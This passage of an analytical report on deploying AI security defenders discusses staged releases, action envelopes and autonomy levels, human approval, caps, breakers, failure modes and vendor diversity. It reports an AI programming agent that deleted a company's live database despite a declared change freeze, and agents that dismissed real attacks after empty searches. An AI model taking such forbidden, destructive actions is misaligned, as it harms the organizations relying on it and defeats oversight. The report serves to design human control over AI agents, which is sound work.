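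The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the claim about patches misleading because the aviation agency, JPMorgan and the NSA had all given other explanations (Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026)). But the claim is well supported for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after patching. The patching followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The NSA's explanation, scheduled maintenance, is consistent with Clayton's because organizations often install patches during that time.

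The evidence that patches caused the banks' problems is weaker. JPMorgan's "software bug" could have come from a patch, but the company has not said so. The banks were under pressure, though. Forlini reports that Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a congressional official who said that organizations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for.

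The administration's statement that nothing linked the outages is probably true if it means that no single attacker or faulty product caused them.

Organizations that receive the same alert can fail together even if they all use different software. Suppose that 100 organizations each install one risky patch a month, and that each patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage. If they choose their days at random, a day with three or more outages occurs in about one month in 700. If an alert makes them all patch on the same day, the chance of three or more outages that day is about one in three. The average is two outages a month in both cases. In practice, rushing would also leave less time for testing, which would raise the 2%.

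Spreading updates out also helps. Two hospitals that rely on each other in emergencies can agree to patch on different days, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Smaller batches also make faults easier to find. If each of 50 patches has a 0.5% chance of breaking something, installing them together has a 22% chance of causing a fault, and if one occurs, staff have 50 possible causes to check.

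Microsoft's outage shows the limits of staging. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that a July update introduced the defect, which did no visible harm for about four months. It then overwhelmed servers when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft (2026) adds in its incident report that the defect affected a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows. A canary group of ordinary Windows machines therefore could not have revealed it, and no vendor waits four months between stages. A test that deliberately overloaded servers using that configuration might have found it.

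The outage also affected Defender and Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing devices. Customers who needed either service that day to stop one of their own updates may have had to wait.

### Releasing changes to AI defenders

For an AI defender, a release is any change that could alter its judgement or actions, including a new model, a reworded instruction, an additional tool, a new source of records or new program code. Changes around the model were enough to make Claude Code worse, but vendors may be tempted to treat instructions as mere text, as CrowdStrike once treated its rules as mere data.

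A vendor that rents its model from a provider can move to a new version in stages only if the provider keeps the old version running during the move. The vendor should therefore ask for a fixed version and a period when both the old and new versions are available. If the provider changes the model without notice, the vendor cannot stage the change or restore the earlier version.

If the new version writes its conclusions into a memory that agents at other customers can read, its errors can spread beyond the canary group to customers who still have the old version. The vendor should give the canary group a separate memory until the new version has passed its checks.

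Waiting periods also have to be longer, because a wrong judgement may appear only when a rare event occurs. Suppose a new model misjudges a kind of data transfer that each organization makes once a year, on a different day. A canary group of 50 organizations has only a 13% chance of including such a transfer on any one day, but an 85% chance over two weeks. The number of machines at those organizations makes little difference, because detection depends on how many relevant events the new version encounters. The vendor can save time by replaying stored records of rare events, such as company mergers, software migrations and year-end backups, through the new version before release.

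The vendor can also run the new version alongside the old one on the same live cases, with only the old version's decisions taking effect, and have staff examine the disagreements. Because the new version cannot block anything, the vendor can try it on far more cases than a canary group would provide. If it would wrongly block one legitimate email in 10,000 that the old version lets through, a million emails will produce about 100 examples.

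This method roughly doubles the cost of running the model. Staff who look only at disagreements between the two versions will miss errors that both make. Because the new version cannot act during the trial, the trial also cannot show the effects of its actions, such as whether isolating one server would have stopped ten others from working. A sensor component that runs in the kernel can crash a machine even if it has no permission to block anything. The new version therefore still needs a canary group after the trial.

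No rollout procedure helps when something other than a new release of the defender triggers the fault, as with model M's mistake about the scanner update at hospitals A and B. M could have passed every stage a year earlier, and every copy of the defender would already have full power to act when the scanner update arrived.

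## Limiting what a defender may do without approval

If model M mistakes the scanner update for an attack, the damage at hospitals A and B depends on what their defenders may do without approval. If they can only raise an alarm, someone spends a morning investigating it, but if they can isolate every scanner at once, the imaging department has to close.

Such mistakes are common enough to plan for. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that investigate security incidents. One agent recognized 461 of 475 real incidents but mistook 85 of 319 harmless alerts for attacks. If one alert in ten were real, about 70% of that agent's "attack" verdicts would be wrong, because harmless alerts would far outnumber real ones. Microsoft's 99% figure for the detectors behind its automatic containment is much better, but those detectors have a narrower job.

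### The action envelope

An action envelope is the set of actions, with limits, that a defender may take without asking a person. Ghanem proposes that a named person who is accountable for the results should set it in advance, so that the human decision comes before the emergency. Inside the envelope, the defender acts at machine speed, and people check a sample of its actions afterwards. Any other action needs approval, even if waiting for it means the defender can't act in time.

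Ghanem defines five levels of autonomy. A single defender will usually have different levels for different actions.

| Level | What the defender does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Supplies information at most | Carry out the action |
| 1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| 2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out once approved | Approve each action |
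| 3, bounded autonomy | Acts within the envelope | Set the envelope, watch, stop the defender if necessary, check a sample |
| 4, full autonomy | Acts | Find out afterwards, if at all |

Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have. Consequence is how much harm the action does if it is wrong. Reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important, is whether and how quickly someone can undo the action. Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person needs to review the decision. Verifiability is whether something independent of the AI model, such as a fixed rule or a software test, can check the decision. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the information used to make the decision.

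Level 4 requires a fast automatic undo, little potential harm, a good independent check and little exposure to attackers. Sorting duplicate alerts qualifies. Level 3 suits actions that are too urgent for review, if they are easy to undo or check. Level 2 is for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo, when there is time to ask. An action drops to level 1 if nothing independent can check it and it is either very harmful or open to manipulation.

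An action can meet the conditions for two levels at once. Blocking an address is urgent and easy to undo, which suggests level 3. But attackers choose the traffic that the defender sees, and often no independent source can confirm its verdict, which suggests level 1. Ghanem puts blocking with an automatic expiry at level 3, so he apparently treats reversibility as decisive. An organization that adopts his rule should write down which criterion takes priority in such cases.

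Ghanem always reserves some decisions for people, including changing the envelope itself, switching off another security control and replacing a model. People should also decide whether to delete backups, because an organization needs them to recover from other mistakes.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let AI agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action their agents take. If both figures describe the same organizations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit every action. The figures cover AI agents in general, so the share may differ among organizations that use AI defenders.

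### Four actions compared

The ratings below for blocking, isolating a production machine and installing an AI-written patch are Ghanem's own. The others apply his criteria to cases he does not discuss.

| | Block an outside address for an hour | Isolate a laptop | Disable an administrator's account | Patch a hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Usually low | Low | High | High |
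| Undo | Automatic | One command | Quick, if another administrator can log in | Only with a tested rollback |
| Time for review | Seconds or minutes | Minutes | Minutes | Usually hours or days |
| Independent check | A list of suppliers' addresses | A list of planned work | Rarely any | Software tests |
| Attacker's influence | High | Moderate | High | Low for a vendor's signed patch |
| Highest level | 3 | 3 | 3 for a short suspension, otherwise 2 | 2, or 3 with tests, a canary group and automatic rollback |

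Even the actions that are easiest to allow without approval need conditions. Thousands of unrelated services may share one address at a large cloud company, so blocking that address can cut off a supplier. An isolated laptop must keep its connection to the defender's console, or someone will have to reconnect it in person.

The administrator's account is the hardest case because an attacker who controls it can do serious damage in minutes, but an attacker can also provoke a defender into locking out the people who would stop the attack. Ghanem's criteria, strictly applied, might allow the defender only to give advice, which would leave the attacker in control while someone read it. A reasonable compromise is to let the defender end the account's sessions and suspend it for 15 minutes while a second administrator decides what to do. The defender should never be able to suspend the last working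 administrator's account or the emergency account.

Rolling back the hospital server may restore the program but not the data. If the patch changes the format of patient records, the old version may not be able to read what staff entered after the change. So the hospital should test the rollback on a copy of the server with realistic records before it allows level 3.

### How well people review a defender's decisions

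One objection to level 2 is that human approval is slow and often a formality. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that a large company gets more than 3,000 alerts a day, and cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep up. Analysts in the experiment described next spent an average of 50 to 57 seconds on each email. At that rate, 3,000 alerts would take 42 to 47 hours of work a day, and most alerts take longer to judge than an email.

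The trade press has reported that analysts miss three times as many attacks when an AI tells them a case is safe, as in Antipov's *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026), on a Russian security site. The figure matches the one in Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which tested Microsoft's phishing agent. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

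Bono had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 reported emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without them. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order but did not know it. The real agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono invented two wrong verdicts for each set, marking one attack as harmless and one harmless email as malicious.

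| Planted error | Analysts who saw the verdict and got it wrong | Control group who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack labelled "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

The first difference, which is the source of the "three times", is statistically significant. The second is not, and Bono concludes from this that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Even if that is true, more than half of the analysts would have approved the mistaken block, so the finding offers little reassurance to someone who relies on analysts to approve a defender's actions.

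Real approvers may do better than Bono's analysts, who earned four points for recognizing an attack and only one for clearing a harmless email. This scoring encouraged them to call doubtful emails malicious. The planted harmless emails also came from a pool of five.

Bono also argues that showing people the emails the agent has dismissed has little benefit, since they mostly agree with it, but his own figures support a different policy. When the agent wrongly labeled attacks "not malicious", analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54% of them, and analysts who saw no verdict caught 83%. If the agent closes such reports by itself, nobody catches those attacks. Reviewing every dismissed email would take a lot of analysts' time, but an organization could give them a random sample with the verdicts hidden. This would also produce more false alarms, since analysts who saw no verdict flagged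 35% of the ordinary harmless emails, compared with 14% for those who saw the verdicts.

There is some evidence that analysts at a working security centre exercise independent judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes seven tickets in which an AI assistant called the activity malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had linked a computer to a piece of malware because the alert's background reference mentioned that malware. In four others, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analyst saw nothing more to do. These cases show that analysts do overrule the AI, but not how often they accept its mistakes.

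More review can also mean more missed attacks. In a mathematical model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), increasing the share of alerts that analysts have time to review from 12% to 100% lowers the false-alarm rate after review from 12.6% to 0.7%. It also lowers the detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks. Analysts' accuracy is fixed in the model, but Bono's results suggest that it depends on the AI output they have just seen.

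Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, checking a sample of those taken within a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than asking people to approve every one. Nobody has yet tested this directly. For the few actions that need approval, he recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, practise regularly without it and occasionally receive planted errors. A reviewer who has never overruled a machine known to make mistakes isn't really checking its decisions.

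### Actions that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. They use "prevention" to mean making the harmful action impossible beforehand, for example by never giving the agent the permission it would need.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. An AI agent causes an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 in about 0.6% of its work sessions, and its owner wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. About 60% of those worst sessions contain the irreversible loss, so the average loss across them is at least $30,000. In their simulation, where most such losses exceed the minimum, the average is about $148,000. Spending more on review or on ways to undo actions can't bring the average below the owner's limit, because in their model neither affects the irreversible loss.

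The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review stops a share q of the irreversible acts, the $148,000 shrinks to (1 − q) times that amount. Review would be sufficient on its own if it stopped at least 98.3% of them. Bono's analysts rejected 46% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, and at that rate an average of about $80,000 would remain. People would presumably think harder about wiping a server than about an email, but 98.3% is a very high rate to expect.

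Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot stop an act that is complete the moment it begins, however many monitors there are. Monitoring can work if there is a delay between the command and the point of no return. They count such a delay, or a confirmation step, as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. Their objection to watching and reacting afterwards is therefore compatible with requiring approval first.

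Designers of defenders can often create that delay. A defender can quarantine a suspicious file for 30 days before deleting it, or save a copy of a server before patching it. If Microsoft Defender had quarantined the shortcuts it deleted in January 2023, customers could have restored them without special scripts. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which an AI programming agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions declaring a freeze on changes. The data was recovered from a saved copy. The agent's vendor then separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

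A defender's action can cause permanent harm even when the action itself is easy to reverse. Reconnecting a hospital scanner takes seconds, but a patient whose stroke went undiagnosed while it was disconnected may never recover. Limits on what a defender may do without approval therefore have to cover which machine it acts on and for how long, as well as the kind of action.

For reversible actions, monitoring works if people or software can notice and respond before the damage exceeds what the organization can tolerate. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a trading agent's position would drift to its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second detects the drift in about 3.5 seconds, but one that checks every 30 seconds is too late, however accurate it is.

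### Caps, protected lists and breakers

A cap on the number of machines or accounts a defender may touch per hour gives people time to notice a mistake. Suppose a hospital can cope with losing 60 computers. A defender that wrongly isolates ten a minute reaches that number in six minutes. With a cap of 20 an hour, it takes about two hours, because the defender uses up each hour's allowance in the first two minutes.

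A cap on actions taken without approval has to apply to the whole organization. If each sensor quarantines files independently, as in McAfee's 2010 failure, a thousand sensors can each take one permitted action and together quarantine a file on a thousand machines. Sensors must either request approval from a central service before acting or receive a small allowance of actions from it in advance. A cap does not prevent crash failures, because a crash is not an action the defender takes deliberately.

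Organizations also need a list of protected systems and accounts that the defender may not isolate or disable without approval, such as login servers, backup systems, medical scanners and emergency accounts, because counting the defender's actions does not show whether they affected anything important. Attackers who learn what is on the list will prefer those targets. The defender should still monitor everything on the list and raise alarms, and it can isolate an unlisted machine that is attacking a listed one.

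Even if each customer caps automatic actions, the total across customers can be very large. If 600 customers each allow 20 isolations an hour, one shared misjudgement can disconnect 12,000 machines in an hour while every customer stays within its limit. Only the vendor can see the pattern across all customers. It could install a breaker, which halts one kind of automatic action when that action surges across many customers and asks for human approval instead. There seems to be no public account of a vendor doing this, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

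A vendor has 2,000 customers, and its defender isolates machines at ten of them in a normal hour. The breaker trips when 30 customers are affected within an hour. If isolations at different customers were independent, the breaker would trip by chance about once in 450 years. One morning a legitimate software update starts rolling out to 600 customers at a rate of ten per minute, and the defender flags it as malicious on 40 machines at each.

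| Limits in place | Machines wrongly isolated in the first hour |
|---|---|
| None | 24,000 |
| Cap of 20 an hour at each customer | 12,000 |
| Cap and breaker | 600 |

The breaker trips after three minutes, when 30 customers have each lost 20 machines. If a wrongly isolated machine costs $2,000 in lost work, the breaker saves $22.8 million compared with the caps alone.

Suppose instead the surge is a real ransomware attack, which also reaches ten more customers a minute and starts on only a few machines at each. The defender is right to isolate those machines, but the breaker stops it from doing so after three minutes. Until the vendor recognizes the attack and resets the breaker, each new victim has to approve the isolation itself. Suppose a third of these victims are too slow and lose $1 million each.

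| Time the vendor takes to decide | Customers attacked in that time | Customers too slow | Extra loss | Mistaken surges per real one at which the breaker breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 300 | 100 | $100 million | 4.4 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | About 17 | About $17 million | 0.7 |

The breaker is therefore much more useful if the vendor has experts on duty at all hours who can decide in minutes. The vendor can also make it less restrictive. After it trips, the defender might still be allowed to isolate one or two machines per customer, or to isolate machines for ten minutes at a time. Customers could choose in advance whether isolation continues or waits, since a bank may prefer that it continue and a hospital that it wait.

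An attacker might trip the breaker on purpose by staging obvious attacks on 30 small customers just before attacking a large one. To make this harder, the vendor can have the breaker halt only isolations that share a trigger, such as one detection rule or one software update. The staged attacks would then have to resemble the real one, which would give the vendor's staff an early look at it.

### When a defender loses its data or its model

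A defender also needs instructions for when it can't judge activity because it can't read a file or reach its model. It can keep using the last version that worked, let activity through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Cloudflare now prefers the last good version wherever possible, in its bot check and elsewhere. Where there isn't one, its engineers have decided service by service whether reduced protection is better than no service.

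The last good version is usually the best choice for detection rules and models, which lose little value in a few hours, but a poor one for information that must be current, such as a list of cancelled passwords. An old copy of that list would readmit someone whose access the organization has just withdrawn. Old versions should also expire, or a defender might run on outdated rules for months without anyone noticing.

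When the defender fails, it should let activity through if an interruption would do more harm than a period without checks. For example, a doctor should be able to open a patient's record even if the defender cannot score the login. An attacker may try to cause such a failure to get in, so the defender should raise an alarm whenever it lets activity through unchecked, and simpler protections should stay on.

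Blocking is right when people can tolerate a delay and a single unchecked action could do lasting damage, such as creating an administrator account, making a very large payment, or installing a software update whose signature the defender cannot verify.

An AI defender that loses access to its model can fall back on fixed rules and a smaller set of permitted actions. It may still block a known malicious file, but a person should approve any isolation that would have depended on the model's judgement. Each temporary block also needs a setting for what happens if it expires while the defender is still unavailable. A laptop can stay isolated until someone checks it, but a scanner should probably be reconnected.

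Missing data is more dangerous when the defender doesn't treat it as a failure. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that AI agents investigating alerts often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned no records. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, that a log never arrived, or that the agent searched in the wrong place. The study's own system, AIDA, averaged about one empty result per investigation, but it never decided on a real attack without finding some records. In a test on 1,247 alerts, it missed seven attacks and passed on to analysts 23 of the 26 that all five other methods had missed. A defender that finds no records should therefore report the outcome as unknown and leave the alert open.

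Most customers will probably keep whatever failure settings the vendor chose. If a model provider's servers go down, every defender that depends on them will fail open or closed at the same moment. If they fail open, an attacker who notices the outage has many unguarded targets at once, and if they fail closed, many organizations stop work together.

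## Using different defenders

If a model provider's servers fail, a defender built on another provider's model can keep working. There are three ways to use different defenders: one organization can run two, the organizations in a sector can each choose a different one, or a vendor can put several models inside one product. These choices protect against different failures.

| Choice | What it helps with | What it does not help with |
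|---|---|---|
| Two defenders on every machine | Attacks that only one of them misses | Crashes, because either defender can crash the machine |
| Two defenders, each on half of the machines | Crashes and wrong actions, which stop only half of the machines | Attacks that get past one defender, which still succeed on its half |
| Different defenders across a sector | Failures of many organizations at once | How often any one organization fails |
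| Different models inside one product | One model's misjudgement, or its withdrawal | The vendor's own faulty updates and instructions |

Suppose two defenders fail independently, and each crashes every machine it runs on in 1% of years. An organization that installs both on every machine loses all its machines in about 2% of years, twice as often as with one defender. If it instead installs each defender on half of the machines, it loses half of them in about 2% of years and all of them in 0.01%. The split works best within each department. A hospital ward that loses half its workstations can keep working slowly, but it may have to stop if they all run the same product and crash together.

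### Programs written separately by people

Software engineers have long asked whether different programs, such as different defenders, would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method works well if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on the same million random inputs.

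Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Given each program's failure rate, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes without talking to one another. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities had shared faults.

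Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience.

### Programs written by AI agents

The method remained rare outside safety-critical systems, largely because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have begun to experiment with the method again.

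*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. It combined five AI programming tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

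Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and, for each group, counted the inputs on which at least two programs failed. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group.

Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The published figures imply that, without that program, voting would have reduced the average number of failures only from about 173 to about 123. They also imply that 18 of the 48 programs, including some in each of the three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting cannot correct that fault when at least two of the three programs in a group have it, as was the case in 31% of the groups. A single program chosen at random would have had the fault 38% of the time, so voting was only slightly safer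 in this respect. More than half of the single programs never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers more varied tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Reliability, measured as the share of problems on which a program or a group of programs that voted passed every test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

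| How the group of three was formed | Share of the gain expected from independent failures |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% |
| Same model three times | 27% |
| At least two different models | 44% |
| Least similar pair of models | 59% |

Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the style of the instructions made hardly any. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 0.97, was less reliable than the better of the two alone, at 0.98. A buyer should therefore compare any combination with the best single product, not just with an average one.

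Some of the shortfall from independence comes from tests that are hard for every model, rather than from similarities between models, because Nogueira and colleagues calculated the expected gain as if all tests of a program were equally hard. Among the models they tested, which did not include the largest, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. Kim and colleagues, however, found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers to exam questions. It is therefore unclear whether newer models will make voting more useful.

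### Why unclear instructions defeat a vote

Having several models vote reveals an error only when they disagree. If an instruction is ambiguous, models trained on similar text will often interpret it the same way. Suppose a hospital tells its defender to isolate computers that copy many files outside working hours. Three models may all take "working hours" to mean nine to five and vote to isolate computers that the night shift is using to copy many files.

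Ron and colleagues found such an ambiguity in two of the specification's 15 launch conditions, which did not make clear how to measure an angle. Two mathematically equivalent methods gave different answers after rounding. But the fault that 18 programs shared came from a clear requirement whose geometry was easy to get wrong. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

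Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults they found to their specification, and Nogueira and colleagues deliberately chose problems with precise descriptions. Clear instructions therefore remove one cause of shared errors, but some tasks remain hard for every model.

Adding models cannot correct a wrong instruction. Ghanem argues that however many models vote, they still judge activity against a specification they did not write, so the people responsible for the system have to decide what that specification should say. The hospital could replace "working hours" with each department's actual shifts. It could also have several models explain how they would apply a draft instruction to a few awkward cases. If their answers differ, the wording probably needs work, although agreement does not prove that it is clear.

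### What the programming tests leave unknown

The programming experiments used random inputs, but attackers choose theirs. The 419 inputs that defeated 18 programs were 0.04% of the million tested. An attacker who discovered them would use only those, and every attack would defeat the 31% of groups with the shared fault.

Every input to the programs also had a correct answer and included all the data needed to calculate it. A defender often has to judge an event from partial records, and may not know even afterwards whether it was right. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with AI defenders facing live attacks.

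The rule for combining verdicts matters a lot, as the earlier example shows. In that example, 10% of attacks are hard, and each defender misses half of the hard attacks and 1% of the others. The defenders decide separately.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One defender | 5.9% |
| Majority of three, if all misses were independent | 1.0% |
| Majority of three, with hard attacks | 5.0% |
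| Two defenders, either of which can act | 2.5% |
| Two defenders, both of which must agree | 9.3% |

Voting barely helps in this example because most misses are hard attacks, which each defender catches only half the time, and a majority vote of three such defenders also catches only half. Letting either of two defenders act alone catches more attacks than a vote of three, but it also allows the wrong actions of both. If each defender independently flagged 1% of harmless events, about 2% of harmless events would lead to a wrong action under this rule, compared with 0.01% if both had to agree.

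An organization can use different rules for different actions. It might let either defender raise an alarm or block an address for an hour, but require both to agree or a person to approve before a server is isolated.

### The monoculture debate

Computer security experts have argued for more than twenty years about whether variety is worth its cost. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. Geer defended this view the same year in *Monoculture*, an exchange with Dave Aucsmith (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). His main worry was an attack that turns each victim into a new attacker, which spreads most easily when all computers are alike.

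Popular products also attract more attacks. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using a common product the "monoculture penalty". *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites a model in which writing malicious software for Apple's Mac is not profitable for criminals until the Mac has at least a sixth of the market.

Aucsmith replied that variety costs money, and that airlines standardize their fleets even though one design defect could ground every plane. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. Bruce Schneier, who had signed Geer's 2003 report, later accepted much of this criticism. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) added that two products provide very little variety compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that protect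 South American farmers from a single disease. Geer has written in ACM Queue that having all computers alike and having them all different both have advantages.

One of the critics' arguments has weakened since then. Schneier pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in other ways, including their antivirus programs, and Aucsmith also named antivirus software as a source of variety. Organizations that share a defender as well as an operating system lose part of the protection this variety provides. Differences in network settings can slow a worm, but they do little against a bad update that every customer's machine accepts.

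Birman and Schneider (2009) made a different case for uniformity in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. (Fred Schneider is a Cornell computer scientist, not the Schneier quoted above.) They proposed combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which software randomly changes details of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps data in memory, without changing what the program does.

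Their reasoning appears in more detail in a report on a workshop held for the US Air Force, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). It divides attacks into three kinds:

- Configuration attacks exploit badly chosen settings. Uniformity helps, because experts can prepare one secure configuration for everybody.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, but random changes to each copy can stop an attack that depends on the exact layout of memory.
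- Trust attacks exploit one computer's trust in another. Variety can make these worse, because an attacker needs only one weak system to get into a network.

The first point is a good reason not to buy a second defender that nobody has time to configure. But automated diversity does little against the failures in this report's main cases. It changes a program's layout but not its rules or judgements, so every copy of McAfee's software would still have quarantined the same Windows file. It also works by turning a takeover into a crash, which, according to the workshop report itself, does not help systems that must stay available, such as a hospital's.

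The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage* nevertheless uses the argument to defend a concentrated market. The argument is about attacks, but the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. Random memory layouts would almost certainly not have prevented it, because the sensor would still have tried to read a value that wasn't there.

### What a second defender costs

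Staffing is usually the largest cost of running two defenders. Staff have to learn two consoles, investigate two sets of alerts and follow two vendors' changes. Schneier expects the total to be less than double because some of the work overlaps, but he thinks one system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by people who know them less well. The Wilson Center's *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage* adds that governments are already short of skilled staff.

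Adding a second defender also gives attackers another target. Defenders can read almost everything on a machine and often run in the kernel, so a flaw in one can give an attacker complete control. If attackers have a 2% chance each year of finding a serious flaw in any one product, an organization that runs two products on every machine has about a 4% chance of being exposed each year.

Two sensors on one machine can also interfere with each other. Both inspect the same files as programs open them, which slows the machine, and one may treat the other's virus signatures or repairs as malicious. The organization can reduce these conflicts by letting only one sensor block activity and configuring each to ignore the other's folders. But attackers who learn this may hide malware in those folders.

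The least visible drawback is that each vendor has less data to learn from, since vendors learn from attacks on all their customers. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed using uniformity this way in *Application Communities*, where identical copies of a program share the work of watching for attacks and warn one another. If a sector divides its machines among four vendors, each vendor sees only part of what happens there. Vendors can make up for some of this by exchanging attack reports, but a false report would then reach all of them.

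However, joining a large pool is not always safer. Geer, Jardine and Leverett compare a small company that stops 75% of attacks with a large provider that stops 99.9%. If the company would face only one attack on its own, it is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287, because beyond that the provider is more likely to suffer at least one successful attack than the company would have been. The calculation assumes that one successful attack on the provider harms every customer, as a poisoned update would but most attacks would not.

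### What a sector gains from several vendors

Suppose every organization in a sector uses the same defender, and its vendor has a 10% chance each year of a failure that stops all its customers. The whole sector then stops in one year in ten, on average. Now suppose four independent vendors have equal shares of the sector, and each has the same 10% chance of failure.

| Vendors that fail during the year | Probability | Share of organizations affected |
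|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | None |
| One | 29.2% | A quarter |
| Two | 4.9% | Half |
| Three | 0.4% | Three-quarters |
| Four | 0.01% | All |

The sector now has an outage in 34% of years instead of 10%, but all four vendors fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years, and they would hardly ever fail on the same day. In both cases, an average of 10% of organizations are affected each year.

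Using different defenders therefore helps when harm grows faster than the number of organizations affected. Suppose a city has four hospitals, each of which treats 90 emergency patients a day and has room for 30 more. If a hospital's defender fails, its emergency department closes for one day. The other three hospitals can take all 90 patients if one department closes, but 360 patients have nowhere to go if all four close at once.

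| Average per year | One shared vendor | Four independent vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital closures | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Patients without care, if hospitals cannot divert them | 36 | 36 |
| Patients without care, if hospitals can divert them | 36 | About 0.02 |

Having four vendors prevents nearly all of the harm if the hospitals can divert patients to one another, because two hospitals would close on the same day only about once in 6,000 years. If the hospitals are too far apart or too full to do this, having four vendors only spreads the same harm over more days.

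That benefit shrinks quickly if the vendors share a component. Suppose all four rent the same foundation model, which fails in 2% of years, and each vendor's total risk is still 10%. All four hospitals then close together once in 50 years, and the average number of patients without care rises from 0.02 to about seven a year. This is still much lower than 36, but most of the remaining harm comes from the shared model.

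Variety can also make things worse. Suppose that a hospital cannot operate without a laboratory, a pharmacy supplier and a blood bank. If all four organizations use one defender, a failure stops the hospital in 10% of years. If they use four unrelated defenders, at least one of the four fails in 34% of years, and the hospital stops each time. Variety helps organizations that can replace one another, such as neighbouring hospitals, but harms those that all have to work at once, unless each has a backup.

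### How to choose a second defender

A buyer should first decide which failure the second defender is meant to guard against. A buyer that wants to keep working through a crash or a bad update needs a second product with its own update pipeline, cloud service and login, running on separate machines. Otherwise one bad update can make both products fail, as a bad feature file did to both versions of Cloudflare's proxy in November 2025. A coding error the next month, by contrast, affected only the older version.

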